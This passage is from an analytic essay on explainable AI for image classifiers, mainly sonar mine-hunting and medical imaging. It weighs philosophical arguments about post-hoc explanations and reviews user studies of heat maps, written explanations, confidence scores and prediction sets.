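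The angle of view can have the same effect. Shaya trained networks on 40 vehicle types seen from 15 degrees, and on 30 of those types seen from 60 degrees as well. At 60 degrees, the networks correctly identified the other ten types only 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when no type had training images from that angle. They labeled 89.5% of those images as one of the 30 types, apparently because they had learned to associate the steeper view with those types. The steeper view changes how the vehicle itself looks, so a map could highlight the vehicle even when the angle had caused the wrong label.

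Removing the background from images may not remove the effects of dataset bias. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a system by Bassi and Attux in which one network isolates the lungs and another classifies them. The system's heat maps agreed with the areas that radiologists considered important, but the experiments still showed signs of bias from the dataset.

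A more direct way to test whether a classifier relies on the background is to show it the same vehicle on different ground. Shaya reports that when Geng and colleagues swapped the ground in MSTAR test images, accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%.

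## Whether an approximate explanation can give understanding

An operator whose classifier has been right about 197 of its last 200 high-scoring contacts may well know that the next one is a mine without understanding why the classifier labelled it a mine. The operator may have no idea, for example, whether the label would have been the same if the shadow had been half as long. Someone who understands why a thing happened can use the reason to work out what would have happened in other circumstances, and this ability comes in degrees. An engineer who knows roughly how long a shadow must be for the label to change understands the label better than an operator who knows only that the shadow mattered, but the operator still has some understanding of it.

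Philosophers call knowledge factive because nobody can know something false, such as that a mine is there when there is no mine. They disagree about whether understanding is factive too. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) describes the two sides. Factivists hold that genuine understanding needs completely true explanations, and that simplifications are only useful tools. Non-factivists hold that an approximate model can itself give understanding. The dispute matters for neural networks because a complete explanation of one would be as hard to follow as the network itself, so explanations that people can follow will usually be simplified.

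The standard example is the ideal gas law, which falsely treats molecules as points that do not attract each other. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in 24 litres, the law gives a pressure of 1.04 bar. The van der Waals equation, which accounts for the molecules' size and attraction, gives a pressure only 0.4% lower. When the gas is compressed to half a litre at the same temperature, the law gives 50 bar and the van der Waals equation gives 40. A student who learns the law surely understands something about gases. Factivists can accept this, because the student can draw from the law the true belief that molecular size and attraction hardly matter at low pressure. On either view, a student who took the simplification literally would misunderstand gases.

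### A second model with its own reasons

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, argue that post-hoc explanations are unlikely to help doctors understand a classifier. They mainly have in mind methods in which a second algorithm fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs, and the simple model supplies the explanation. Their objection, which Rudin shares, has three premises:

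1. The explanation model computes something different from the classifier.
2. It sometimes gives different outputs from the classifier.
3. A model that differs in both ways probably gives little understanding of why the classifier chose its label.

Babic and colleagues add that such explanations leave people with a false impression of understanding, which they call "ersatz understanding".

Rudin argues that a simple model used to explain a classifier must disagree with it somewhere, because a simple model that matched it perfectly could replace the classifier. If the explanation model is wrong 10% of the time, a user who cannot tell when it is wrong cannot trust it.

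The toy radar detector, with its score of $0.5T + 0.1S + 0.3TC$ for vehicle, shadow and background, illustrates both differences. If all eight combinations count equally, LIME replaces the detector with

$$g = -0.075 + 0.65T + 0.10S + 0.15C.$$

This formula's score is wrong by 0.075 for every combination. If the detector raises an alarm above 0.7, the formula still predicts all eight labels correctly, but it misrepresents the reason for them, because in the formula the background adds to the score even when there is no vehicle. If the threshold is 0.65, the formula gets one label wrong. For a vehicle and its shadow without the dirt track, it gives 0.675 and predicts an alarm, but the detector gives 0.6 and raises none. Seven correct labels out of eight is close to Rudin's 90%, but the one error is in the case that matters most to an operator heading into the forest.

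Some post-hoc explanations, however, do not come from a second model. When occlusion shows that covering the background lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.6, that result is a fact about the detector. Rudin assumes that an explanation has to reproduce the whole classifier, but a statement about one change can be true without doing so. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, notes that defenders of counterfactual explanations use the same reasoning to argue that these explanations cannot be false. Sullivan replies that these methods still select a few counterfactuals from many, and the selection can distort a person's understanding of the classifier even if every selected counterfactual is true.

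### Explanations as scientific idealisations

In 2022 the philosopher Will Fleisher defended methods such as LIME against the objection. He accepts that their models differ from the classifier and sometimes give different results, but points out that the ideal gas law also differs from the behaviour of real gases. As Sullivan describes the argument, LIME resembles a good scientific idealisation because it simplifies, highlights the features that make a difference, and focuses on the pattern behind one decision.

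The argument works well for an example that Ribeiro and colleagues gave when they introduced LIME. They deliberately trained a poor classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. LIME's explanation greyed out the animal and left the snow. A developer who saw the explanation would have understood something true and important about the classifier, even though the classifier, unlike LIME's model, did not compute a weighted sum of patches.

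Sullivan asks when an idealisation succeeds. Fleisher's kind of idealisation may distort only what makes no difference to the result. Sullivan contrasts the gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution that RIVM, the Dutch health institute, built in 2021. To save computing, the model treated nitrogen from roads as travelling only 5 kilometres, but nitrogen from farms as travelling much further. It therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the simplification did not last.

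One test Sullivan proposes is to remove every combination of the features that an explanation treats as irrelevant and check that the label stays the same. Occlusion fails this test on the mine classifier that needs either a highlight or a shadow, because it scores both features zero even though removing both changes the label. Shapley values give each feature a nonzero score.

Sullivan concludes that LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations all risk failing as idealisations. The evidence about LIME and SHAP is partly indirect, because Sullivan knows of no experiment that runs the removal test and relies partly on work by Slack and colleagues, who made both methods hide the feature that mattered most. Their result is a good reason to distrust explanations from a supplier with something to hide, but it is weaker evidence of how the methods perform on a navy's own classifier.

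### What a blank patch means

Sullivan argues that the gas law succeeds mainly because its users know enough physics to see where it idealises. A physicist who reads that molecules have no size knows that this cannot be literally true, and takes it to mean that size can be ignored. Many people who receive explanations of a classifier know little about how it works. A blank patch on a heat map does not look false in the same way, so an operator might think the classifier ignored the patch when it used the patch a little or, if the map was made with Grad-CAM, counted it against the label.

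A navy could teach its operators to read blank patches, but it would be harder to teach them where an explanation stops being accurate. Physicists had to discover only once that the gas law fails at high pressure, and they can apply this to every new sample. LIME fits a new formula to each image, so someone would have to find the formula's limits again for every contact. Sullivan notes a related difference, that idealisations in science usually leave out particulars to reveal a general pattern, whereas methods like LIME distort the classifier's general behaviour to describe a single case.

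Oh tries to solve this problem with "bounded factivity", the idea that an explanation can be true within limits, provided that its users acknowledge those limits and test what it suggests. For the radar detector, a bounded explanation might be that covering the background alone lowers the score by 0.3, and that nobody has tried covering it together with anything else. An operator could learn something from this without being misled. Heat maps do not normally come with a statement of their limits, and Oh admits that he has no measure of how tight the limits need to be.

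Oh's main example is a study in which Klein and colleagues trained networks to recognise type 2 diabetes in images of pancreas tissue. The best network gave most weight to two less studied types of cell and to nerve tissue, rather than to the beta cells central to most accounts of the disease. The explanations also led the researchers to look at nearby fat cells. In people with diabetes, these were significantly closer to the clusters of hormone-producing cells, after allowing for age, sex and body mass index.

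The explanations suggested where to look, but the evidence came from the measurements, which would have provided it even if the explanations had misrepresented the network. Babic and colleagues make an exception for a similar case, in which researchers use approximations to generate hypotheses they can test, so both sides largely agree about scientists. An operator could test a hypothesis about a sonar contact by sending a diver, but the explanation was supposed to help the operator decide whether to send one.

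### Opacity or missing evidence

In an earlier paper, which Oh summarises, Sullivan argues that people can understand the world through a model even if it is opaque, and that a more serious obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it represents. Suppose sea trials show that mines in a certain area cast longer shadows than rocks, and experiments show that the classifier responds to shadow length. An operator could then understand why an echo is evidence of a mine, even though nobody can say what each of the network's 25 million weights does.

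Sullivan's claim is about understanding the world, but a person can also want to understand the classifier, and the two are hard to separate in practice. High accuracy on the MSTAR radar images looks like strong evidence of a connection between a network's labels and tanks, but the labels depend partly on the grass around the tanks. Researchers discovered this without tracing the network's weights, so Sullivan is right that full transparency is unnecessary. But people need some idea of what the label tracks, or they may collect evidence about the wrong connection.

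Maya Krishnan (2020) doubts that interpretability is a problem that needs solving in its own right. Krishnan argues that the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. In Krishnan's view, people usually want interpretability for a further purpose, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and they can often achieve that purpose in another way. For example, an operator who only wants to know whether a contact is a mine can rely on a classifier with a good record on the same seabed.

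Babic and colleagues similarly recommend that regulators ask for clinical trials of medical classifiers instead of explanations. Doctors prescribe approved drugs without knowing much about the trials behind them. Babic and colleagues would also let users request the output for altered inputs, which is much like occlusion except that the user chooses the alterations.

Krishnan's argument is less convincing when the purpose is to understand the classifier. An engineer repairing a classifier that fails on gravel already has a record of its failures and needs to find what causes them.

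### Reasons that a colleague can check

Inkeri Koskinen argues that scientists cannot rationally trust results a colleague obtained from an opaque classifier unless someone can describe the basis of the classifications and take responsibility for it. Koskinen denies that post-hoc explanations make this possible. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) replies that the human mind is opaque too. His example is a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She supports the diagnosis by pointing to amyloid plaques, her training on thousands of scans and her past accuracy. Neither she nor anyone else can be sure that nothing else influenced her, but her colleagues have good reason to accept the diagnosis. Peters thinks that an opaque classifier with a post-hoc explanation can in principle provide the same kinds of reason.

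The neuroradiologist's training and accuracy are part of her record, and a classifier can have a record without any explanation. An explanation might add the equivalent of the plaques. The plaques are evidence of Alzheimer's whether or not they led to her diagnosis, and a colleague can check that they are there, so her account could justify the diagnosis even if it were a reconstruction. A heat map can similarly draw an operator's attention to a shadow that the operator knows how to judge. But the operator's own judgement of the shadow then provides the reason, and the map only shows where to look. The operator may have learned something about the object without learning anything about the classifier.

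Koskinen also wants to know whether the choices made during the classification were acceptable, which depends on what the classifier really used. Peters answers that developers can find this out by masking the highlighted features, comparing several explanation methods, or adding noise to see whether the explanation changes. He accepts that current methods may still need much improvement.

He also describes developers who use SHAP to find features with little influence, remove them, retrain the classifier and run SHAP again to confirm the change. This is weaker than his other suggestions because if SHAP was wrong about the features the first time, it may be wrong again, much as Roxanne learned nothing about her fuel gauge by rereading it. Masking is a better test because it uses the classifier's own outputs. These checks give reasons to the people who run them and to anyone who can examine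 the results, but an operator who receives only the heat map does not know whether anyone has checked it.

### Human experts also reconstruct their reasons

People often give reasons that did not influence them. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) cites 1977 research by Nisbett and Wilson in which people explained their preferences with plausible reasons that had not determined their choices. We still rely on people who do this, and on people who cannot give a reason at all, such as a craftsman who knows where to strike a chisel but cannot explain how they know.

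Zerilli argues in *Explaining machine learning decisions* that a machine doing a human's job should normally meet the same standard of explanation as the human. When a council bans tall buildings, it gives two or three reasons, such as protecting nearby parks, and nobody expects it to describe the brain processes behind the decision. Zerilli thinks a machine's explanation can be just as idealised, provided it lets people predict what the machine will do with other inputs much better than by chance.

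Heat maps often fail this requirement because highlighting part of an image, such as a shadow, does not give the operator a rule to apply to new cases. Zerilli's examples are rules that anyone can apply, such as one that classes an offender as high risk if the offence is serious enough and the offender is above a certain age.

The comparison with human experts also leaves out how much we know about people. A radiologist's colleagues know some of the things that might mislead her, such as tiredness or an unusual scan. They would not expect her to diagnose Covid from the marker letters on an X-ray, as DeGrave and colleagues' networks partly did. They can also ask her what would change her mind, and object if she ignores the reasons she gave when she reads the next case. A heat map does not constrain the classifier in this way, because the classifier will process the next image the same way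 whatever the map showed.

Oh points out that researchers can examine a model's internal states systematically, which they cannot do with an expert's mind. They can also run a classifier on a thousand altered copies of an image without the earlier copies affecting its later outputs. A developer may therefore be able to test a classifier's explanation more thoroughly than anyone could test a radiologist's, but this helps the operator only if someone has done the testing and reported the result.

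### Good advice for the wrong reason

Chacón Sartori's March 2026 study challenges the view that a good explanation is a sign of competence. It tested language models, mainly Claude Opus 4.5, not image classifiers. In one task, the model tried to make programs run faster by changing the instructions to a compiler, the software that translates code for the processor, and stated why each change should help. The changes helped 72% of the time, but only 41% of the stated reasons matched the measurements. If both figures cover the same changes, at least 31% of all changes helped even though the stated reason did not match the measurements.

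In one case, the model recommended processing several pieces of data at once to reduce cache misses, which occur when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed at about 22.2%, so something else must have caused the improvement.

The pattern reversed when the model adjusted the training of a small image network, where it had more direct evidence of what was going wrong. Its explanations matched the measurements 90% of the time, but its changes helped only 60% of the time. Once, it correctly identified that training had become unstable, then chose a remedy that increased the error by 52%.

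Chacón Sartori compares the successes with the compiler to Gettier cases and calls them epistemic luck. He argues that understanding requires a system to act well because of a correct explanation, not merely to produce both. But he also suggests that the model succeeded because its training data contained decades of sound advice about compilers, in which case its successes were not luck. A mechanic who has learned which repairs work will usually fix the car, even with a mistaken theory of engines. A customer could reasonably rely on the mechanic's record, but the theory would mislead a customer deciding what to do about a different engine.

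The study compared the models' explanations with the behaviour of the hardware, so it is limited evidence about whether those explanations reflect the models' own reasons. The model may have chosen the change because its computation associated that change with fewer cache misses. In that case its explanation was faithful to the model even though it was wrong about the processor.

The figures are also uncertain. The scoring could count a correct reason as wrong if its effect was too small to measure, or a wrong one as correct if the measurement changed for some other reason. An appendix on how many earlier steps the model could see gives much lower success rates for the model's changes, 33% with five steps and 20% with ten. At those rates, the model's changes would have helped less often than its explanations passed in the main experiment (41%).

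A vision-language model could easily label a sonar echo "mine" correctly but wrongly cite a long shadow as its reason. An operator who believes that explanation will wrongly expect the model to miss the next mine if it casts a short shadow. The operator would have learned just as much about the seabed from the label alone, without forming a false belief about the model.

### Who gains understanding

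Fleisher's defence succeeds for developers who want to know which features to investigate. They know that LIME's formula leaves out combinations of features, and they can measure its errors and alter the image to test what it suggests. Oh's defence succeeds for scientists who want ideas about tissue or the seabed and will test them independently. Peters has a good answer for reviewers who ask whether a classification rests on acceptable reasons, provided the checks he lists have been passed and the reviewers can see the results.

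The rationalisation objection is most convincing for an operator who sees one unlabelled heat map and asks why the classifier chose "mine". It still allows a narrower, true explanation, such as how far the score falls when a particular shadow is covered. If the operator only wants to know whether there is a mine, Krishnan, like Babic and colleagues, is right that a classifier's good record in similar waters can answer the question without any explanation.

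An operator gains some of a developer's advantages if they can cover parts of an image, rerun the classifier and later find out what the divers saw. After a few hundred contacts, such an operator might know where the explanations tend to mislead, as a physicist knows where the gas law fails.

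## What people learn and do when they are shown explanations

In most experiments on explanations, people see an image, a label and perhaps a heat map, and then answer a question. They cannot cover parts of the image and rerun the classifier. Researchers ask different kinds of question, and a heat map that helps people answer one kind can be useless for another.

Some experiments ask people to predict what the classifier will do, such as which label it will give or whether it will be right. Good predictions show that people have learned something about why the classifier gives its labels, or what those labels correspond to. Other experiments ask about the image itself, such as whether an X-ray shows a tumour, so correct answers are evidence that people know what the image shows. Someone can do well at one task but not the other. For example, an operator who has learned that a classifier mistakes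 boulders for mines can predict its labels well and still be unable to tell a boulder from a mine.

A further measure is appropriate reliance, meaning how often people follow the classifier when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. This also bears on knowledge of the object, because someone who relies appropriately can tell true labels from false ones. Accuracy alone does not show this. If the classifier is right on a share $p$ of the images, and people give the right answer on a share $a$ of those and a share $c$ of the rest, then

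$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)\,c.$$

If a classifier is right 90% of the time, an operator who accepts every label also scores 90% but catches none of its mistakes. An operator who accepts 95% of the correct labels and rejects 45% of the wrong ones gets the same score.

Many studies also ask people how much they trust the classifier, but someone it has misled may report as much trust as someone it has helped. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) measured both trust and ability. They showed 166 people, recruited as graduates in information or communication technology, maps from Grad-CAM, LIME or guided backpropagation, and gave them tasks such as estimating the classifier's accuracy. Grad-CAM improved people's abilities most, but the three groups did not differ in trust or in satisfaction with the explanations. Ratings of trust and satisfaction therefore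 would not have identified the most useful maps.

Mathematical tests of the maps would not have helped the hospital either, because guided backpropagation scored better on them even though its maps hardly change when someone scrambles the network's weights. The experiment had no group without maps, so it cannot show that even Grad-CAM was better than no maps.

### Mixed results from 68 studies

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 studies of people working with saliency maps, 47 of which included a baseline without explanations. Of these, 26 (55.3%) found a benefit, 14 (29.8%) found harm, and 33 (70.2%) found no effect. The categories overlap because one study can test several conditions. A study that found a benefit overall and harm in one condition counts equally under both, so the percentages do not show how large or consistent the effects were.

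The 68 studies also vary in quality. Only about half reported a statistical analysis of how well people performed. At least 62% used laypeople, and only six used experts in the kind of image shown.

The kind of task explains much of the disagreement. Maps mostly helped with wrong predictions when the task was about the AI, but only with correct ones when it was about the image.

Yang and colleagues, whose experiments Müller includes, suggest that the first pattern arises because people tend to assume a classifier will get an image right if they find it easy themselves. That assumption already leads people to the correct prediction when the classifier is right about a familiar image, so a map adds little. But when the classifier is wrong about an image that looks easy to them, a map that highlights something odd can alert them to the mistake.

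When people use a map to judge what an image shows, it draws their attention to particular features. The map usually highlights a relevant feature, such as a sign of disease, when the prediction is correct, but it may make something harmless look suspicious when the prediction is wrong. Sayres and colleagues found this with doctors examining eye photographs for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina. The maps improved diagnosis when the disease was present, but they also led doctors to diagnose it in healthy eyes.

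This is a problem for the sonar operator, who has to judge what the image shows and most needs help with false alarms. When the classifier mistakes a rock for a mine, a heat map may direct the operator's attention to the features that make the rock look like a mine.

Even when the task is about the AI, maps don't help with every kind of mistake. In three experiments, Colin and colleagues asked people to predict a classifier's labels. The maps helped people detect a bias and learn how the classifier told two similar kinds of leaf apart. They did not help people predict when the classifier would confuse two similar species of fox, presumably because the maps looked almost the same for right and wrong labels. Mines and rocks that cast similar shadows could cause the same problem.

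In several studies, the quality of the map made surprisingly little difference. When Chu and colleagues asked people to estimate ages from photographs of faces, people did no worse with distorted maps than with normal ones. The participants probably already knew where to find wrinkles but had trouble estimating an age from them. In another experiment, well-placed maps made people agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong.

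Saliency maps were more consistently useful for teaching. In two studies that Müller cites, people who received saliency maps as feedback while learning to classify similar categories later did better on a test. A navy could train new operators in the same way, using saliency maps of confirmed mines. The operators would learn more about what mines look like and could use that knowledge at sea without a map.

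### Sonar operators and heat maps

*AI Explainability and Acceptance* reports the experiment closest to the operator's situation, in which people classified sonar images with several levels of assistance, from none to target recognition with heat maps. *A Deep SAS ATR explainability framework assessment*, which also describes operator tests with these maps, lists the measures as the probability of correct classification, the probability of a false alarm and the time taken.

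The heat maps did not improve the classifications, and they slowed the operators down. Half of the operators still saw some use in them. That might be a reason to expect operators to accept the software, but it is not evidence that they would find more mines.

A likely explanation is that the maps marked features the operators could already see. The highlight and shadow are usually visible in a sonar image of a single object, but it is hard to tell whether a mine or a rock produced them, and a patch of colour over the shadow does not help with that. Maps might be more useful during the search, when an operator has to find a small object in a large area of seabed.

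### Factory workers and radiologists

Heat maps helped professionals in two randomised experiments. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, asked workers at a Siemens factory to find defective electronic products, and radiologists to find lung lesions on chest X-rays. All participants saw a score from the AI between 0 and 100, and some, chosen at random, also saw a heat map.

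The workers inspected 200 images each and made 9,600 assessments in total, which implies 48 workers. The 113 radiologists inspected 50 X-rays each. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of defects or lesions people found and the share of normal images they passed.

| | Score only | Score and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| **Factory workers** | | |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% |
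| Followed correct predictions | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Overruled wrong predictions | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| **Radiologists** | | |
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Followed correct predictions | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled wrong predictions | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The factory workers relied on the AI more appropriately in both respects. They found 93.0% of the defects with heat maps and 82.0% without, and took about five seconds per image either way. Their balanced accuracy was slightly higher than the 95.6% the AI achieved alone.

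The radiologists' accuracy rose for a different reason. Heat maps made them more willing to agree with the AI, which was usually right, but hardly better at telling its correct predictions from its mistakes. Without maps, they followed 72.4% of its correct predictions and 42.3% of its wrong ones, a difference of 30 percentage points. With maps, they followed 82.1% and 49.2%, a difference of 33 points.

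The radiologists found 90.4% of lesions with or without the maps, compared with 71.4% for the AI alone. Given their balanced accuracy, the gain must have come from normal X-rays. The group without maps wrongly reported a lesion on about 32% of these, and the group with maps on about 23%. The AI did so on only 7%, so agreeing with it more often would have reduced the radiologists' false alarms.

The same shift could make a mine hunter less accurate. In the earlier example of a classifier whose alarms were true 27% of the time, suppose that heat maps changed the operator's behaviour as much as the radiologists'. The operator would accept 9.7 percentage points more of the true alarms and reject 6.9 points fewer of the false ones. The share of alarms that the operator judged correctly would change by

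$$0.27 \times 9.7 - 0.73 \times 6.9 \approx -2.4$$

percentage points. This is only an illustration, because the radiologists' figures cover normal predictions as well as alarms. A navy might also accept the extra dives, since the operator would miss fewer of the mines that the classifier had flagged. But the operator would not have become better at recognising mines.

### Clinicians and biased models

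A heat map could be most valuable when it reveals that a classifier is using the wrong evidence. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether clinicians notice this. They showed 457 American hospital clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked them how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

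The clinicians saw predictions from a standard model for some patients and from a deliberately biased model for others. One biased model, for instance, rated pneumonia as likely whenever a patient was 80 or older. A random half of the clinicians also saw heat maps. Without any AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
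|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased predictions did far more harm than the standard ones did good, and the maps did little to prevent it. The groups who saw biased predictions differed by only about two points, which could be due to chance. A map that doesn't highlight the relevant part of an X-ray should give clinicians a reason to doubt the prediction, but it can only help if they recognise it as one. Adebayo and colleagues similarly found that people shown heat maps did not clearly reject faulty dog-breed classifiers.

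### When people can check the claim

Fok and Weld suggest that explanations help only when they let people verify the AI's answer. The factory experiment fits this view. Workers in both groups had a reference picture of a faultless product. A heat map that marked one corner of a circuit board showed them where to compare the two pictures, so they could check for themselves whether a component was missing. They did not need to know how the AI worked, or even whether the map was faithful.

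Radiologists can look at the marked spot too, but they normally have no picture of the same lungs without the suspected lesion, so they still have to decide whether a pale patch is a lesion or, say, a blood vessel. A sonar operator is in a similar position unless the navy has an earlier image of the same seabed. If it has one, a heat map could point to an object that was not there last month. The operator could confirm that the object is new as easily as checking the missing component, but it might still be something harmless, such as an oil drum.

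Results also depend on what researchers compare the explanations with. In one experiment that Müller describes, people chose between four possible labels with a map for each, but the labels had names such as "class 1". People did better than chance, which is unsurprising because only the maps distinguished the options. Schemmer and colleagues, in an analysis not limited to images, found that people given explanations did better than people working alone, but found no benefit over seeing the AI's prediction without an explanation. Only the second comparison is relevant to an operator who already has the label.

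Even a gain from explanations over the prediction alone can be misleading. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) asked 57 people to check 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones, based on network and flight records. The participants had experience with AI but were not necessarily drone operators. Participants first judged each alert themselves, then reconsidered it with the AI's verdict alone, with a dashboard of explanations, or with a chatbot that put the same kinds of explanation into words.

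| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Agreement with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Both kinds of explanation improved accuracy, but the AI was right on 14 of the 20 alerts, so accepting every verdict would have given a score of 70%. The explanations mostly moved people closer to accepting every verdict. With the chatbot, people who started with the right answer nearly always gave it up when the AI disagreed. An operator needs to keep the right answer in that situation to catch a false alarm.

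Expertise can make explanations more or less helpful. Experts can better check a claim about an image, but they also need less help finding the relevant part. They may reject too many correct predictions, as the radiologists did, and a push towards agreement then makes them more accurate. The same push can only make laypeople less accurate if they already accept nearly all of the AI's predictions. Knowing about AI doesn't necessarily make explanations more helpful. Müller cites a study in which AI experts gained no more than laypeople from heat maps when they classified everyday objects.

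The kind of map that helps may also depend on the radiologist's experience. Famiglini and colleagues found that more experienced radiologists looking for bone fractures did better with detailed maps than with coarse ones. For less experienced radiologists, colour mattered more, and they did better with ordinary heat maps than with maps whose colour showed whether the AI had found a fracture.

The news site DHInsights reports a study in which clinicians were shown explanations written by a language model. Their diagnostic accuracy improved by 17.7% with the explanations and by 25.8% with the prediction alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The explanations did make the clinicians' confidence match their accuracy more closely. An operator whose confidence improved in the same way could send a diver to the doubtful contacts first, even without classifying more contacts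 correctly. In defence, *From Transparency to Trust* describes a doctoral project on detecting objects in infrared and ordinary images, which includes a planned experiment on whether explanations lead to over-reliance when the system's reliability changes.

### Explanations in words

A written explanation can convey more than a heat map, but whether it helps people seems to depend on the task. In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) used visual puzzles, in which people had to find the missing picture in a three-by-three grid, and logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT).

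In a first experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation, which was either a paragraph or a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation.

In two further experiments, groups of 20 people received different kinds of help, and each person answered ten questions. The AI was right on six of the ten. The table shows how often people were right overall, and how often they found the correct answer when the AI was wrong.

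| Help besides the AI's answer | Puzzles: accuracy | Puzzles: right when AI was wrong | LSAT: accuracy | LSAT: right when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | – | 48.5% | 27.5% |
| Heat map | 55.0% | – | – | – |
| Explanation by a language model | 57.0% | 16.2% | 72.5% | 47.5% |
| Explanation by a human expert | – | – | 55.5% | 36.2% |
| Probability of each answer | 60.5% | 37.5% | 47.0% | 35.0% |

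The first version of the paper, from April 2026, concluded from the puzzles that fluent explanations make people more confident and more reliant on the AI without reliably making them more accurate. A revision in August, retitled *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, softened this conclusion. On the puzzles, none of the kinds of help was significantly better than the AI's answer alone, but with only 200 answers per group, a difference of seven percentage points could easily arise by chance. The advantage of written explanations on the LSAT questions is much larger and remains in the revision.

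People could probably check the explanations more easily on the LSAT questions than on the puzzles. The LSAT questions and their explanations were both text, so a reader could compare each step of the argument with the question and notice where it went wrong. People without help solved only about a quarter of the puzzles, and someone who cannot see the pattern in a puzzle would have trouble judging a written explanation of it.

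Written explanations of sonar images could resemble either task. An operator can check a claim that the shadow is three times as long as the highlight by measuring both. But if the claim is that the texture is typical of a manufactured object, an operator without experience of such textures can only choose whether to believe it. Checking the explanation does not show whether the model used the shadow or the texture to reach its label.

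The ratings in these experiments are another reason to be careful with reported trust. On the LSAT questions, people who saw probabilities rated their trust higher than those who saw explanations by human experts (4.00 against 3.80 out of 5) but answered fewer questions correctly.

### Confidence scores and prediction sets

A confidence score is the simplest alternative to an explanation. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts* (2020), people judged beer reviews with help from an AI. People alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, and the figure was also 89% when an explanation of the recommendation was added. On the beer reviews and on LSAT questions, explanations of this kind made people's answers worse when the AI was wrong.

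Müller's review includes studies that combined scores with heat maps. Adding maps to scores sometimes improved performance, sometimes made no difference and in one study made it worse. In a study of breast images, heat maps alone did not make radiologists more accurate, but maps together with predictions and scores did. People also find it hard to infer the AI's confidence from a map. In an experiment with images of digits, maps made people agree more with the AI's unconfident predictions and less with its confident ones.

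A score can help an operator only if it is higher for true labels than for false ones. In their drone experiment, Nguyen and colleagues included wrong labels with high scores and correct labels with low scores to prevent people from relying on the score. A change of seabed could accidentally produce the same mismatch. Even a score that ranks contacts correctly can be far too high as a probability, like the score of 0.93 that corresponded to a probability of about 0.18 where mines were rare.

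With a good score, the software can select which cases a person should judge. Cohen and colleagues calculated how the puzzle results would have changed if the AI's answer had been used whenever its probability was well above that of the next best answer, and people had answered the rest. This combination would have been right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60% for the AI alone. They calculated this after the experiment, so the combination still needs to be tested on new puzzles. For mine hunting, the equivalent would be to send a diver to every contact with a very high score and leave the doubtful ones to the operator.

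A prediction set gives several possible labels in place of one. To build it, software takes images whose true labels are known and, for each image, adds up the classifier's scores from the highest down until it reaches the true label. It then chooses a cut-off for this total that would have included the true label for, say, 95% of the images. Suppose the cut-off is 0.90, and a new contact scores 0.60 for "mine", 0.32 for "rock" and 0.06 for "oil drum". The first two scores add up to 0.92, so the set is "mine or rock".

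A set of possible labels shows the operator what else the object could easily be, which a heat map does not. An operator who sees "mine or rock" has a specific reason not to treat the contact as definitely a mine, and knows which two things to compare. The set also grows when the classifier's confidence is lower, so a larger set warns the operator of greater uncertainty.

But the 95% guarantee is an average over all contacts, and it holds only for images like those used to choose the cut-off. If 2% of contacts are mines, sets that never included "mine" could still contain the true label 98% of the time. A navy would need a separate guarantee for mines, which requires enough images of confirmed mines to set their own cut-off.

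In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) asked 600 people to label 16 photographs each, with 1,000 possible labels. The participants saw no prediction, the classifier's best guess with its score, its ten best guesses with their scores, or a prediction set. Twelve of the 16 photographs had heavy blur, snow or frost added, which made the classifier much less accurate.

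People who saw prediction sets were less accurate on the ordinary photographs than people who saw the best guesses, but more accurate on the altered ones. Long sets may be one reason for the poor result on ordinary photographs. More than half of the sets the researchers generated for such photographs had at most one label, but 1,179 out of 25,000 had more than 100. Sonar classifiers usually have far fewer labels, so their sets would be short, though an operator would learn nothing from a set that contained all six of Natarajan and Nambiar's labels.

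People did not seem to recognise when the sets were useful. When Zhang and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to have the same display again, people offered about the same amount for each kind of display and, if anything, undervalued the sets.

Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Straitouri and Rodriguez in which people who could choose only from the classifier's prediction set tended to be more accurate than people who could choose any label, provided the classifier was well calibrated. The restriction prevents people from overruling the classifier when it is right, but at sea it would also prevent an operator from reporting a mine that the classifier had left out of the set.

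## Whether an operator must know in order to act

An operator who sees the prediction set "mine or rock" does not know that the contact is a mine, but may still be right to send a diver. If people can act responsibly without knowing, an explanation that gives no knowledge may be less of a problem than it seemed.

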